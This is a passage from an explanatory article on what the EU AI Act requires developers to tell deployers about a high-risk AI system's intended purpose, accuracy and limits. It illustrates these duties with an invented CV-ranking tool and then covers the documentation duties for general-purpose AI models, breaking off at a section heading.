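# What deployers must legally be told about an AI system's intended uses and limits

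## What is an intended purpose, and who must be told about it?

Organisations often buy the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use, and several bodies of law require the seller to tell the buyer what a system is for, how well it works and where it fails. The most detailed of these duties are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that treats AI systems much as older laws treat machines or medical devices. Much of the Act depends on the system's stated intended purpose.

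Suppose a company buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The tool compares CVs with the job description or with records of past hiring, and returns a "top 5 candidates" list or a label such as "high fit". The company's recruiters can overrule it, but with several hundred applications for one post, they will mostly read the files at the top. The company does not know whose CVs the developer trained the tool on or how it was tested. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, uses almost the same case in its guidance on hiring software, and warns that such a ranking could push down or exclude candidates of one gender or candidates with disabilities.

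The seller here is the developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider". The Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. A firm that pays a contractor to write the tool and sells it under its own brand is therefore the provider. The company that bought the tool is the deployer, meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The applicants are affected persons. The Act applies to affected persons in the EU, but Article 3 does not define the term.

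The developer and the deployer each have part of the information needed for a sound decision. Suppose the developer tested the tool on graduates applying for office jobs, and the deployer hires warehouse staff in a town where half the applicants write in a second language. Neither can know this about the other without being told. The deployer could in principle test the tool itself, but it would need to know how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, and it never finds that out. Even the developer can mostly pass on only measurements of how the tool behaves, and can explain less about why it behaves that way. The European Commission acknowledges on its *AI Act* page, an overview of the law, that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a given decision, and its first example is hiring.

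Of everyone involved, the applicant knows the least. Recruiters know more than applicants about the job, the labour market and the applicants themselves, and the European Commission cites that imbalance as a reason for strict rules on hiring software. Yet the Act's main disclosure document goes to deployers, as the Commission's *Article 13* page explains in setting out its contents. The document protects an applicant only if the developer writes it honestly and the deployer acts on it.

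### The definitions in Article 3

Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends for the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". For example, "ranking job applicants" describes only a use, while "ranking applicants for junior office jobs from CVs written in German, with a recruiter reading every file that the tool marks low" also gives the context and conditions, so a deployer can check its own plans against it. Under the definition, the intended purpose is what the provider states in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation, not what the developer's engineers privately had in mind or what the buyer hoped for.

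Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave or how the system interacts with other systems, whether or not those use AI. Such misuse need not involve bad faith. A recruiter short of time who stops opening files below tenth place is misusing a tool whose instructions call for a look at every file, and this behaviour is predictable. A personnel manager might also plausibly run existing staff through the same tool to decide whom to dismiss. The provider must warn of known or foreseeable risks from such misuse as well as from proper use.

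Article 3(15) defines instructions for use as the information the provider gives to tell the deployer about, "in particular", the system's intended purpose and proper use. The definitions are slightly circular, because the intended purpose is partly whatever the instructions specify, and the instructions are whatever informs the deployer of that purpose. The provider writes both. The EU left all three definitions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows.

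The mention of sales material is what keeps the circle from being too comfortable for developers. A developer has a reason to describe a narrow purpose to regulators, since a narrow purpose may attract fewer duties, and a broad one to customers, since a broad one sells. Because brochures and sales statements count, a web page that promises to find the best people for any role widens the intended purpose, whatever the manual lists. (The definition does not confine "statements" to written ones, so a claim made during a sales demonstration plausibly counts too.)

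Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission would determine a system's intended purpose by reading all the developer's materials together, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If a developer excludes hiring in its terms of service but promotes it in examples or marketing, the exclusion would have no effect. If the materials present a system as suitable for almost any use, without consistently ruling out uses the Act treats as high-risk, the Commission would deem those uses part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

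That last step is debatable. Article 3(13) treats a foreseeable use outside the stated purpose as misuse, whereas on the Commission's reading the same use can count as intended if the developer is silent about it. The Commission's reading seems right as policy, because otherwise developers would benefit from being vague. But the guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

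### Why so much hangs on one statement

Product law mostly applies before any customer has used a product. How strictly the law treats the product, and what tests it must pass, therefore depend on the use that the maker declares.

A system's declared use determines its risk category. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* includes a checklist for developers that puts intended purpose second, after whether the product is an AI system. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the Commission calls the intended purpose the only relevant determinant. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from the list.

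Whether hiring software is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A tool that ranks candidates for an employer is high-risk, but one that ranks vacancies for a candidate, and shows the result to nobody else, falls outside the listed use, even though the matching software in the two could be nearly identical. A program that only turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is not subject to the strict rules either. The rules do apply if the program also works out the qualifications itself or scores CVs against the description.

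Testing also depends on the stated purpose. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so an accuracy figure has legal meaning only in relation to that purpose. A developer whose stated purpose is ranking office applicants does not have to give anyone a figure for warehouse applicants. Misuse is by definition use outside the intended purpose, so the statement that determines what the developer must test also determines when a deployer is misusing the system.

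The weakness is that the developer writes the statement of intended purpose and makes the first assessment of its own system. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, supervise that assessment, but the classification step itself does not require their prior approval.

Drug labels and machinery manuals, which are older, work in a similar way. In regulation, a drug label is the prescribing information that comes with a medicine. It gives the uses the regulator approved, the dose, and the situations in which doctors should not give the medicine. A machinery manual is the manufacturer's instructions for a machine. It covers the intended use, the misuse to expect, and the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after safe design and guards. In both cases, a maker who knows the product writes for a user who knows the patient or the factory floor. They are also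 natural comparisons because researchers have had decades to measure whether people follow them. Nobody can measure that yet for the AI Act's instructions, because the duty to write them does not apply yet.

### What "high-risk" means

The AI Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and imposes few or no duties on most AI systems. High-risk systems are allowed, but the Act's strictest duties apply to them, including the duty to supply instructions for use. The label can apply even if nobody has found the system dangerous. A system can become high-risk in either of two ways.

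One is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services and benefits, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only the uses named within each area count, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it. Recruitment is on the list because, according to the Commission, hiring is the main way into the labour market and hiring decisions can shape a whole career.

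A developer can exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Software that schedules interviews qualifies, but the applicant-ranking tool does not, because its scores materially influence who gets the job. No system that profiles people can use the exemption.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the legal requirements) by a third party. The Commission's overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. Intended purpose matters here too. Since July 2026, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software meant solely for convenience or better performance. A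 component whose failure would endanger someone still counts as a safety component, whatever its intended purpose.

### Which duties bind today

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates shortly before the first.

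The EU's stated reasons were late technical standards and late national authorities. The standards matter because a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

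The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Rules under the AI Act | Start date | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, including intended purpose | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Bans on the first eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Yes |
| Informing people about AI, and marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for marking by generators already on the market) | Yes |
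| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Instructions for use: listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Instructions for use: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose is in force, but the duty to explain that purpose to the deployer of a high-risk system is not. The company with the ranking tool therefore currently has no right under the Act to learn how the developer tested the tool, and must rely on its contract. The transparency rules that began in August 2026 don't give it that right, since they concern telling people about AI and marking its output. Documentation duties for general-purpose models already apply, as do the much older rules on drug labels and machinery manuals. US state laws and the American rules on clinical AI have their own timelines.

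The Digital Omnibus took AI in machines out of the Act's main high-risk regime. It obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

For some deployers, the postponement may also last beyond the new dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers the whole type and model. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 can still sell the unchanged tool in 2029 without ever writing the instructions. Public authorities get firmer protection because systems meant for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. For private employers, whether the duties apply will depend largely on what counts as a significant design change in software that developers update every few weeks.

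## What must the instructions for a high-risk AI system contain?

From 2 December 2027, a company that puts a new applicant-ranking tool on the EU market must supply instructions for use with it. Article 13 of the AI Act lists what they must contain. The article first requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Good instructions therefore can't make up for a system whose output deployers can't interpret. The list is a minimum, so instructions that cover every item may still leave out something the deployer needs.

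Some items apply to every high-risk system, and others carry a condition.

| What the instructions must contain | When |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | Always |
| Intended purpose | Always |
| Accuracy (with its metrics), robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Always |
| Circumstances that may create risks, in intended use or foreseeable misuse | Always |
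| What the system can do to help explain its output | "where applicable" |
| Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about training, validation and testing data | "when appropriate" |
| Information for interpreting the output | "where applicable" |
| Changes the provider has planned in advance | "if any" |
| Human oversight measures | Always |
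| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Always |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "where relevant" |

Most of the conditions depend on a fact, such as whether the developer has planned changes or whether the tool can explain its output. "When appropriate" requires a judgement, which the developer makes first. The phrase applies to only two items, performance for particular groups and information about data. An employer needs those items most if it wants to know whether a tool tested on one kind of applicant will work on another.

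### Drafting the entries for a CV-ranking tool

Article 13 sets no standard for how specific an entry must be, so under each heading the developer of the ranking tool could write a vague sentence that might comply or one that a recruiter could act on. The tool, tests and figures in the draft entries below are invented.

For the intended purpose, the vague version might be "The tool helps recruiters find the best talent faster." It names no type of job and no type of applicant. A usable entry would be:

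> The tool ranks applicants for junior office jobs in Germany and Austria from CVs written in German. It marks each file high, medium or low. A recruiter reads every file marked low before rejecting the applicant. Do not use the tool for manual or senior jobs, or to assess existing staff.

An employer hiring warehouse staff learns from this that it should look elsewhere.

The accuracy entry must give the level that the developer tested and that deployers can expect, along with the metrics. "The tool is 96% accurate" does contain a level, and might pass. Compare:

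> Two recruiters read 4,000 applications for 60 office jobs and judged 800 applicants suitable for interview. The tool marked 2,000 files low, and 80 of these belonged to suitable applicants. If you reject every file marked low, you will lose about one suitable applicant in ten. We did not measure how well anyone later did the job. When we changed only the layout of a CV, the mark changed in 3% of cases. Some applicants hide text in their files to raise their mark. The tool detected 188 of the 200 doctored files we tested.

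The 96% comes from the same test, in which 1,920 of the 2,000 low marks were correct. The other 80 were wrongly given to a tenth of the suitable applicants. The developer can choose which of the two figures to print, because Article 13 requires metrics but doesn't specify which ones. The sentences on layout and hidden text cover robustness and cybersecurity.

The developer must also describe the circumstances that may change these results. A warning such as "With scanned CVs, the tool loses one suitable applicant in four" is more useful than "Performance may vary with the quality of the input", which is true of almost any software, because a recruiter who reads it knows to ask for a different file. The accuracy item covers "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the item on risks covers any "known or foreseeable" one. Read literally, the accuracy item would let a developer keep quiet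 about a drop in accuracy that it can foresee but hasn't confirmed. That is probably loose drafting, and a careful developer would disclose both confirmed and foreseeable drops.

Under risks, "As with any AI system, bias cannot be fully excluded" might pass too. A usable entry names who may lose out and how:

> Applicants with a career break of over a year get low marks from the tool more often than equally suitable applicants without one. This may disadvantage parents and people returning after an illness. Recruiters who are short of time tend to read only the top of the list, and suitable applicants with low marks then lose their chance without anyone opening their file.

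The career break matters even when the employer uses the tool as intended, whereas the hurried recruiter is a case of foreseeable misuse. (Printing the warning doesn't excuse the developer from first removing the risk by design where it can.)

The entry on groups is where vagueness costs the deployer most. "We regularly test the tool for fairness" reveals nothing about the results. The developer could write instead:

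> Of the 150 suitable applicants who wrote in German as a second language, the tool marked 33 low (22%). Of the other 650, it marked 47 low (7%). The rates were 11% for women and 9% for men. Only 14 applicants had declared a disability, too few for a reliable figure.

An employer in a town where half the suitable applicants write in a second language can work out from this entry that the tool would mark down about 15% of suitable applicants, rather than 10%, if the rates hold there. A developer would struggle to argue that such figures are not "appropriate" for hiring software, because the Commission's own guidance warns of rankings that push down women and people with disabilities. It could more plausibly say that it lacks the data, since few applicants state their ethnicity or a disability in a CV. An honest developer would then state in the entry that the data is missing.

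On data, Article 13 requires specifications for the input "or" other relevant information about the training, validation and testing sets. A developer might therefore claim that "Upload CVs in a common file format" is enough. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, take a more demanding view. Together with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they wrote a compliance toolkit for software that scores CVs. For this item the toolkit contains the question whether the instructions cover the characteristics and limitations of the input, validation and testing data. Their reason is that the format, language and template of the CVs, and the mix of people who wrote them, can all affect the scores. On their reading the entry would run more like this:

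> Upload PDF or Word files of one to four pages, in German, with selectable text. We trained the tool on 60,000 applications that 35 employers received between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all were for office jobs.

Three items overlap on the meaning of the output: what the tool can do to explain a result, what the deployer needs in order to interpret it, and the technical measures that help people who oversee the tool to read it. "The score shows how well the candidate fits the role" is arguably worse than nothing, since a recruiter will take it as a forecast. A better entry heads off that reading:

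> A score of 80 means that the CV resembles those of applicants whom employers invited to interview in the past, not that the applicant has an 80% chance of doing the job well. Users should not compare scores across vacancies. They should also ignore differences of fewer than five points, because a change of layout alone can produce them. For each file, the tool shows the three passages that affected the score most.

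Human oversight attracts the emptiest sentences of all, such as "A human always remains in control." The usable version describes work:

> Allow three minutes for each file marked low. For one file in ten, the tool hides its mark until the recruiter has entered their own. If your recruiters agree with the tool much more often when they can see its mark, they are probably following it instead of reading the file.

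An employer can now estimate how much time oversight will take. If 400 people apply and the tool marks half of them low, as it did in the test, a recruiter needs ten hours to read those files. The employer should know that before it buys the tool, because the Act will also require it to use the tool according to the instructions.

The remaining entries are shorter.

| Item | Vague entry | Usable entry (figures invented) |
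|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | "We improve the tool continuously." | "We retrain the tool every quarter. We release a new version only if it marks no more than 10% of suitable applicants low in our standard test, and no more than 22% of those who write in a second language. We send you the results two weeks before release." |
| Resources, lifetime, maintenance | "The tool requires standard IT equipment and regular updates." | "The tool runs in a web browser. We support this version until December 2030. Every six months, ask a recruiter to mark 100 of your own files without seeing the tool's marks, then compare." |
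| Logs | "The system keeps logs." | "For each file the tool records its version, the score, the recruiter's decision and the time. Export the log every month and check whether the share of low marks has risen for any group." |

The developer also benefits from describing planned changes precisely. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization whose first part deals with logging, repeats the Act's definition of a "substantial modification", which covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed the system. Quarterly retraining within stated limits can therefore avoid counting as one, while an unplanned change may count if it affects the tool's compliance or intended purpose.

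### Concise, complete, and without a pass mark

Article 13 requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Being complete conflicts with being concise. The usable entries above are several times as long as the vague ones, even though they describe a fairly simple tool. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues, which breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 questions, gives some idea of how much a developer could say. Most of the answers belong in the developer's own files, since no recruiter would read them, but the developer still has to choose which ones to pass on.

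The article offers a test for that choice, which is whether the type and degree of transparency enable the provider and the deployer to meet their own duties under the Act. By that test, the instructions should include the error rate for second-language applicants, because an employer that doesn't know it can't oversee the tool sensibly, but they probably don't need to name the algorithm. Since the Act allows a digital format, a developer could also put the purpose, the main error rates and the forbidden uses on one page, and link each to a fuller account of the testing behind it. That seems a better way to resolve the conflict than cutting everything to the same medium length.

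Correctness can also conflict with clarity. "One suitable applicant in ten" is easy to understand, but it holds only for applicants like those in the test. Adding every qualification would make the sentence more correct but harder to use.

Article 13 also sets no minimum level of accuracy. The developer must only state what the level is, so the developer of a tool that missed four in ten suitable applicants could comply by disclosing that rate. Article 15 separately requires measures to ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it contains no number either. There is a good argument for leaving one out, since the same articles cover CV ranking, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and no single figure would make sense for all of them.

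The lack of a common metric is harder to defend. An employer comparing two ranking tools may read "96% accurate" in one set of instructions and "loses one suitable applicant in ten" in the other, and not realise that the tools perform identically. Standards could fix this for particular tasks. One international standard in preparation covers how to measure performance in classification and recommendation tasks, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal.

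### Where the content comes from, and who checks it

Much of the content of the instructions comes from work that the Act requires elsewhere. The entry on risks refers to the risk management system in Article 9, the oversight entry to Article 14, the accuracy entry to Article 15 and the entry on logs to Article 12. If the developer never considered career breaks when assessing risks, the instructions won't mention them.

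The sample questions from Punzi and colleagues show what that earlier work might involve for a scoring tool. Under Article 9, a developer could feed the tool varied applicant profiles and compare the scores across demographic or linguistic groups. Under Article 14, the developer would record which aids help a recruiter understand a score, such as examples of CV changes that would have altered it. Under Article 15, the developer would look for errors that originate in other companies' systems. For instance, an update to a language model that the tool runs on could shift the scores even if the developer had changed nothing.

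Before a high-risk system goes on sale, somebody must check that it meets these requirements, including Article 13. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026), either the provider certifies its own system or a notified body, an outside organisation accredited to assess such products, does so. ("XAI" is explainable AI, methods that describe how a system reached its output.) For all the listed high-risk uses except biometrics, the provider certifies its own system. The developer of the ranking tool will therefore decide for itself whether its instructions are complete and clear. It will then declare conformity, affix the CE mark also used on lifts and medical devices, and register the tool in an EU database.

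Hummel and colleagues applied the procedure to a real system under development. The system predicts how long patients will need to stay in intensive care, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when beds run out. The team, which included a lawyer with experience as an appeals court judge, concluded that the system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses and that its developer would assess it without a notified body. They found it unclear whether the system also counts as a medical device. They observe that a developer can thus end up in the role of regulator, and concede that this "can seem counterintuitive".

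For a ranking tool, the customer may well be the first independent reader of the instructions. Self-assessment is normal in product law, and market surveillance authorities can still demand corrections after a sale, but a missing error rate is harder to notice than a badly guarded saw.

A customer buying before December 2027 can ask for the same entries by contract. The Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, advises deployers to secure suitable protections in any contract that may run past that date. A large employer can probably insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept what the seller offers.

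### The missing standards and guidelines

Developers will look to the harmonised standards to learn what "complete" or "appropriate" means in practice. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a European standard, the *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose second part gives requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed that part as under development.

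The one finished standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, is of limited help to deployers, who need to know what the developer must disclose. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July and describes it as a set of requirements for a developer's quality management system, meaning how the developer organises its work.

The related drafts are further along than the one on transparency. Late in 2025, Portail Qualité listed a single draft for logging, transparency and human oversight, which the committee later split into three. The logging draft went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out at about the same time.

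The human oversight part followed in August, when Germany's standards body, DIN, published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments on it until 7 October. It covers tests for automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), training material for the staff who oversee a system, and conditions for leaving oversight measures to the deployer. The logging and oversight drafts each have a clause on instructions for use, so a developer will have to gather the requirements from several documents.

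The timetable is tight. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Yet CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging part, about six months before the duties start. After publication, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act, and a standard gives developers the presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal.

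The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an inquiry into whether the Commission ensures that the standards are developed transparently and inclusively. The inquiry followed a civil society organisation's complaint about how little the standards bodies have to disclose. DIN also charges for access to the oversight draft, with prices starting at €105.20.

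Official guidance does not yet clarify what the instructions must contain either. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers.

### Criticisms of Article 13, and explanation cards

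Hummel and colleagues object that the Act imposes duties without concrete technical requirements and neglects the people who use a system. In their hospital case, the deployer is the management, which wants to comply with the law and have staff accept the system. But the clinicians who read the predictions need a way to tell when to rely on them. Recruiters are in the same position when their employer receives the instructions. The draft oversight standard partly addresses this by covering training and help with interpreting outputs for the staff in charge. It does less for patients or applicants, whose interests the Act largely leaves to the provider and the deployer to protect.

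Punzi and colleagues identify an earlier problem, which is that the developer of a ranking tool that runs on another company's closed language model may not know enough about the model to document the tool properly. This is a serious problem for the entry on training data. It matters less for error rates, because the developer can test the finished tool on 4,000 applications without seeing inside the model. The entries that an employer can most readily act on can largely be completed through this kind of testing.

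*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem that an explanation can be formally correct and still mislead. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, and she could not tell this from the explanation.

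An explanation card adds the missing conditions. The provider analyses how the model behaves on similar cases and explains the result in plain statements. In an example with German credit data, the card advises an applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, but states that this advice holds only while the applicant has no checking account and that a new job or another dependant might change the decision.

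The paper's medical example concerns SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features that went into it:

f(x) = Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x) + E[f(X)]

Here f(x) is the prediction for one patient, each Φ is the contribution of one feature, such as age, and E[f(X)] is the average prediction. Günther and colleagues show a case where the contribution of age rises from younger to older patients, but raising only the patient's age lowers the predicted risk. This happens because the contributions of other features can also change with age. A doctor who sees the rising contribution will naturally conclude that the model predicts more risk with age, so their card plots the largest and smallest change in the prediction when age alone varies, across the patient and similar patients. If the two lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw that conclusion.

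Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers meet the Article 13 items on explaining and interpreting outputs. The provider, who can examine the model, would have to spell out which conclusions are safe, so the user would not have to guess. But each card accompanies a single decision, whereas the provider writes the instructions once for the whole system, so the instructions would still have to explain how to read the cards. The researchers have not yet tested with users whether cards reduce misreadings, and each explanation method and use needs its own design.

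The cards are also hard to apply to CV ranking. They work on tables of features such as age, income and savings, where a provider can define a range of similar cases. Many ranking tools read free text, so the provider would first have to decide what counts as a small change to a CV.

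## What must developers of general-purpose AI say about its uses?

The developer of the applicant-ranking tool can state its purpose in a few sentences because it designed the tool for one job. But many such tools run on another company's language model, and that company can't do the same for its model, which can also draft contracts, translate emails, write software and tutor schoolchildren. No list could cover every use, and "any task that involves text" is too broad for a customer to check its plans against.

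The AI Act partly avoids this difficulty by treating models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies build products on it. A system is a finished product that somebody can use, such as the ranking tool or a chatbot. The Act defines intended purpose only for systems, and only a system can be high-risk. A company that supplies only a model must instead give information to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on that model. A model developer that also sells its own chatbot, as many large developers do, is the provider of a system too, and that system needs an intended purpose.

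### What the model's developer must pass on

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires a developer to keep two sets of documentation. The first covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. The developer must provide it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second is for downstream providers. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.

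The second set must contain at least the items listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. These include the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into, its licence and its acceptable use policy (the developer's rules on what customers may not do with it). The developer must also describe the model's architecture and size, the formats of its inputs and outputs, the tools needed to connect it to other software, and the type, origin and curation of its data. An engineer could start building from this list, but it has no item for accuracy, test results or known failures.

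Most large developers have agreed to a more detailed version in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025 that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Its transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) includes a Model Documentation Form with boxes beside each item showing who receives it.

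| Subject | Downstream providers receive | Only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable kinds of system; acceptable use policy | |
| The model | Architecture, in about 20 words; size, as a range; formats and size limits of inputs and outputs | Main design choices and the reasons for them; exact size |
| Training data | Type, such as text or images; broad origin, such as web crawling; how the developer cleaned and processed it | Amount; languages, regions and subject areas; how the developer selected it; measures against bias |
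| Training process | | Method, computing power and energy use |
| Integration | Tools, hardware and software required | |

The developer of a CV-ranking tool would want several items from the right-hand column. Whether the model was trained mostly on English text, and what its developer did about bias, both affect how the tool will treat an applicant who writes in German as a second language. Annex XII requires "information on the data", which must include type, provenance and curation but isn't limited to them. The form covers little beyond those three. It is also slightly narrower than the annex on model size, because it gives downstream providers a range, while the annex requires the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

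The difficulty of describing an all-purpose model shows most in the entry on intended uses, which has a recommended length of 200 words. A developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. The form's examples of intended uses include "productivity enhancement" and "variety of natural language tasks", which are too broad to narrow the uses much. A developer that lists restrictions instead tells its customers which uses are restricted, but not what the model does well. The entry on suitable kinds of system offers the same choice. Neither entry requires the developer to say how well the model performs in any of the uses.

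### What is missing for the instructions

From December 2027, the developer of a new ranking tool must write the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. The table compares the main items in those instructions with the information the tool's developer gets from the model's developer.

| Article 13 item | What arrives with the model |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Intended tasks and kinds of system, or a list of restrictions |
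| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Nothing specific |
| Risks, including from foreseeable misuse | An acceptable use policy, but no list of known risks |
| Explaining and interpreting the output | Nothing specific |
| Performance for particular groups | Nothing specific |
| Input and training data | Formats and size limits; type, origin and curation of data |
| Planned changes | Nothing in advance |
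| Human oversight, logs | Nothing specific |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance | Required hardware and software, but no retirement date |

Some of these gaps matter less than they appear to in the table. The tool's developer can measure error rates on the finished tool, and oversight and logging depend mainly on how the developer designs it.

Changes to the underlying model are harder to deal with. The tool's developer might promise employers that it will retrain every quarter within stated limits, but it can keep that promise only if the underlying model keeps behaving the same way. Companies that sign the code commit to updating their documentation when a model changes and to keeping old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. The code's transparency chapter does not commit them to warning customers before a change.

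Annex XII also has no heading under which the model's developer would naturally report a known weakness. Suppose the developer has noticed that the model rates people less favourably when their text contains the small grammatical errors of a second-language writer. The tool's developer could discover this only if it thought to test for it.

The annex is only a minimum, though. Article 53 separately requires the documentation to give a good understanding of the model's limitations, so a developer could fill in every field of the form and still fall short of the law. The code contains a partial remedy. Signatories must publish contact details for requests and must supply further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model and comply with the Act. They have 14 days to do so except in exceptional circumstances. The tool's developer might write:

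> What share of the training text was in German? Have you tested whether the model's assessment of a person changes with their name, gender or first language, and what did you find? Can hidden text in a file alter the output? When will you next change or withdraw this version, and how much notice will we get?

This right is more useful to a company that knows what to ask than to a small firm without a machine learning team, the kind most likely to rely on somebody else's model. The model's developer can also claim that some of the information is a trade secret, and the developer initially decides whether it is.

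Article 53 requires anyone who obtains the documentation to treat it as confidential in line with the Act's general confidentiality rules, and Oliver and Bommasani repeat this for all recipients of the form. The tool's developer, however, wants the information largely so that it can warn employers. It can presumably describe a limitation in its own words, or run its own test and publish the result, but it is unclear how much it may pass on directly. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, which would remove the problem.

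Developers of free and open-source models don't have to give downstream providers any of this if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones. Where it applies, the tool's developer has no right to ask questions, but it can keep a copy of the model that nobody can change or withdraw without its knowledge, and test it as much as it likes. This may be more useful for writing instructions than a completed form.

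Article 53 does not require model developers to give documentation to an employer that only buys access to a chatbot, only to companies that intend to build the model into a system.

### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the form and the 14-day limit do not bind it. Meta refused to sign any chapter. According to Euronews (2025), the company complained that signing would hold back innovation and accused Europe of taking "the wrong path on AI".

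Article 53 still applies to Meta and xAI. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signing the code makes compliance easier to show but does not create a legal presumption of it. Only a harmonised standard does that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament timeline.

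For the first year, nobody could punish a developer for poor documentation. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also order a developer to take a model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

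The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 高 describes a channel through which downstream providers can also complain if they believe a model's documentation falls short. A company whose questions about German training text go unanswered can therefore complain to an authority that can fine the developer, though it may hesitate if its whole product depends on that developer's model.

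### Can a developer exclude a use by forbidding it?

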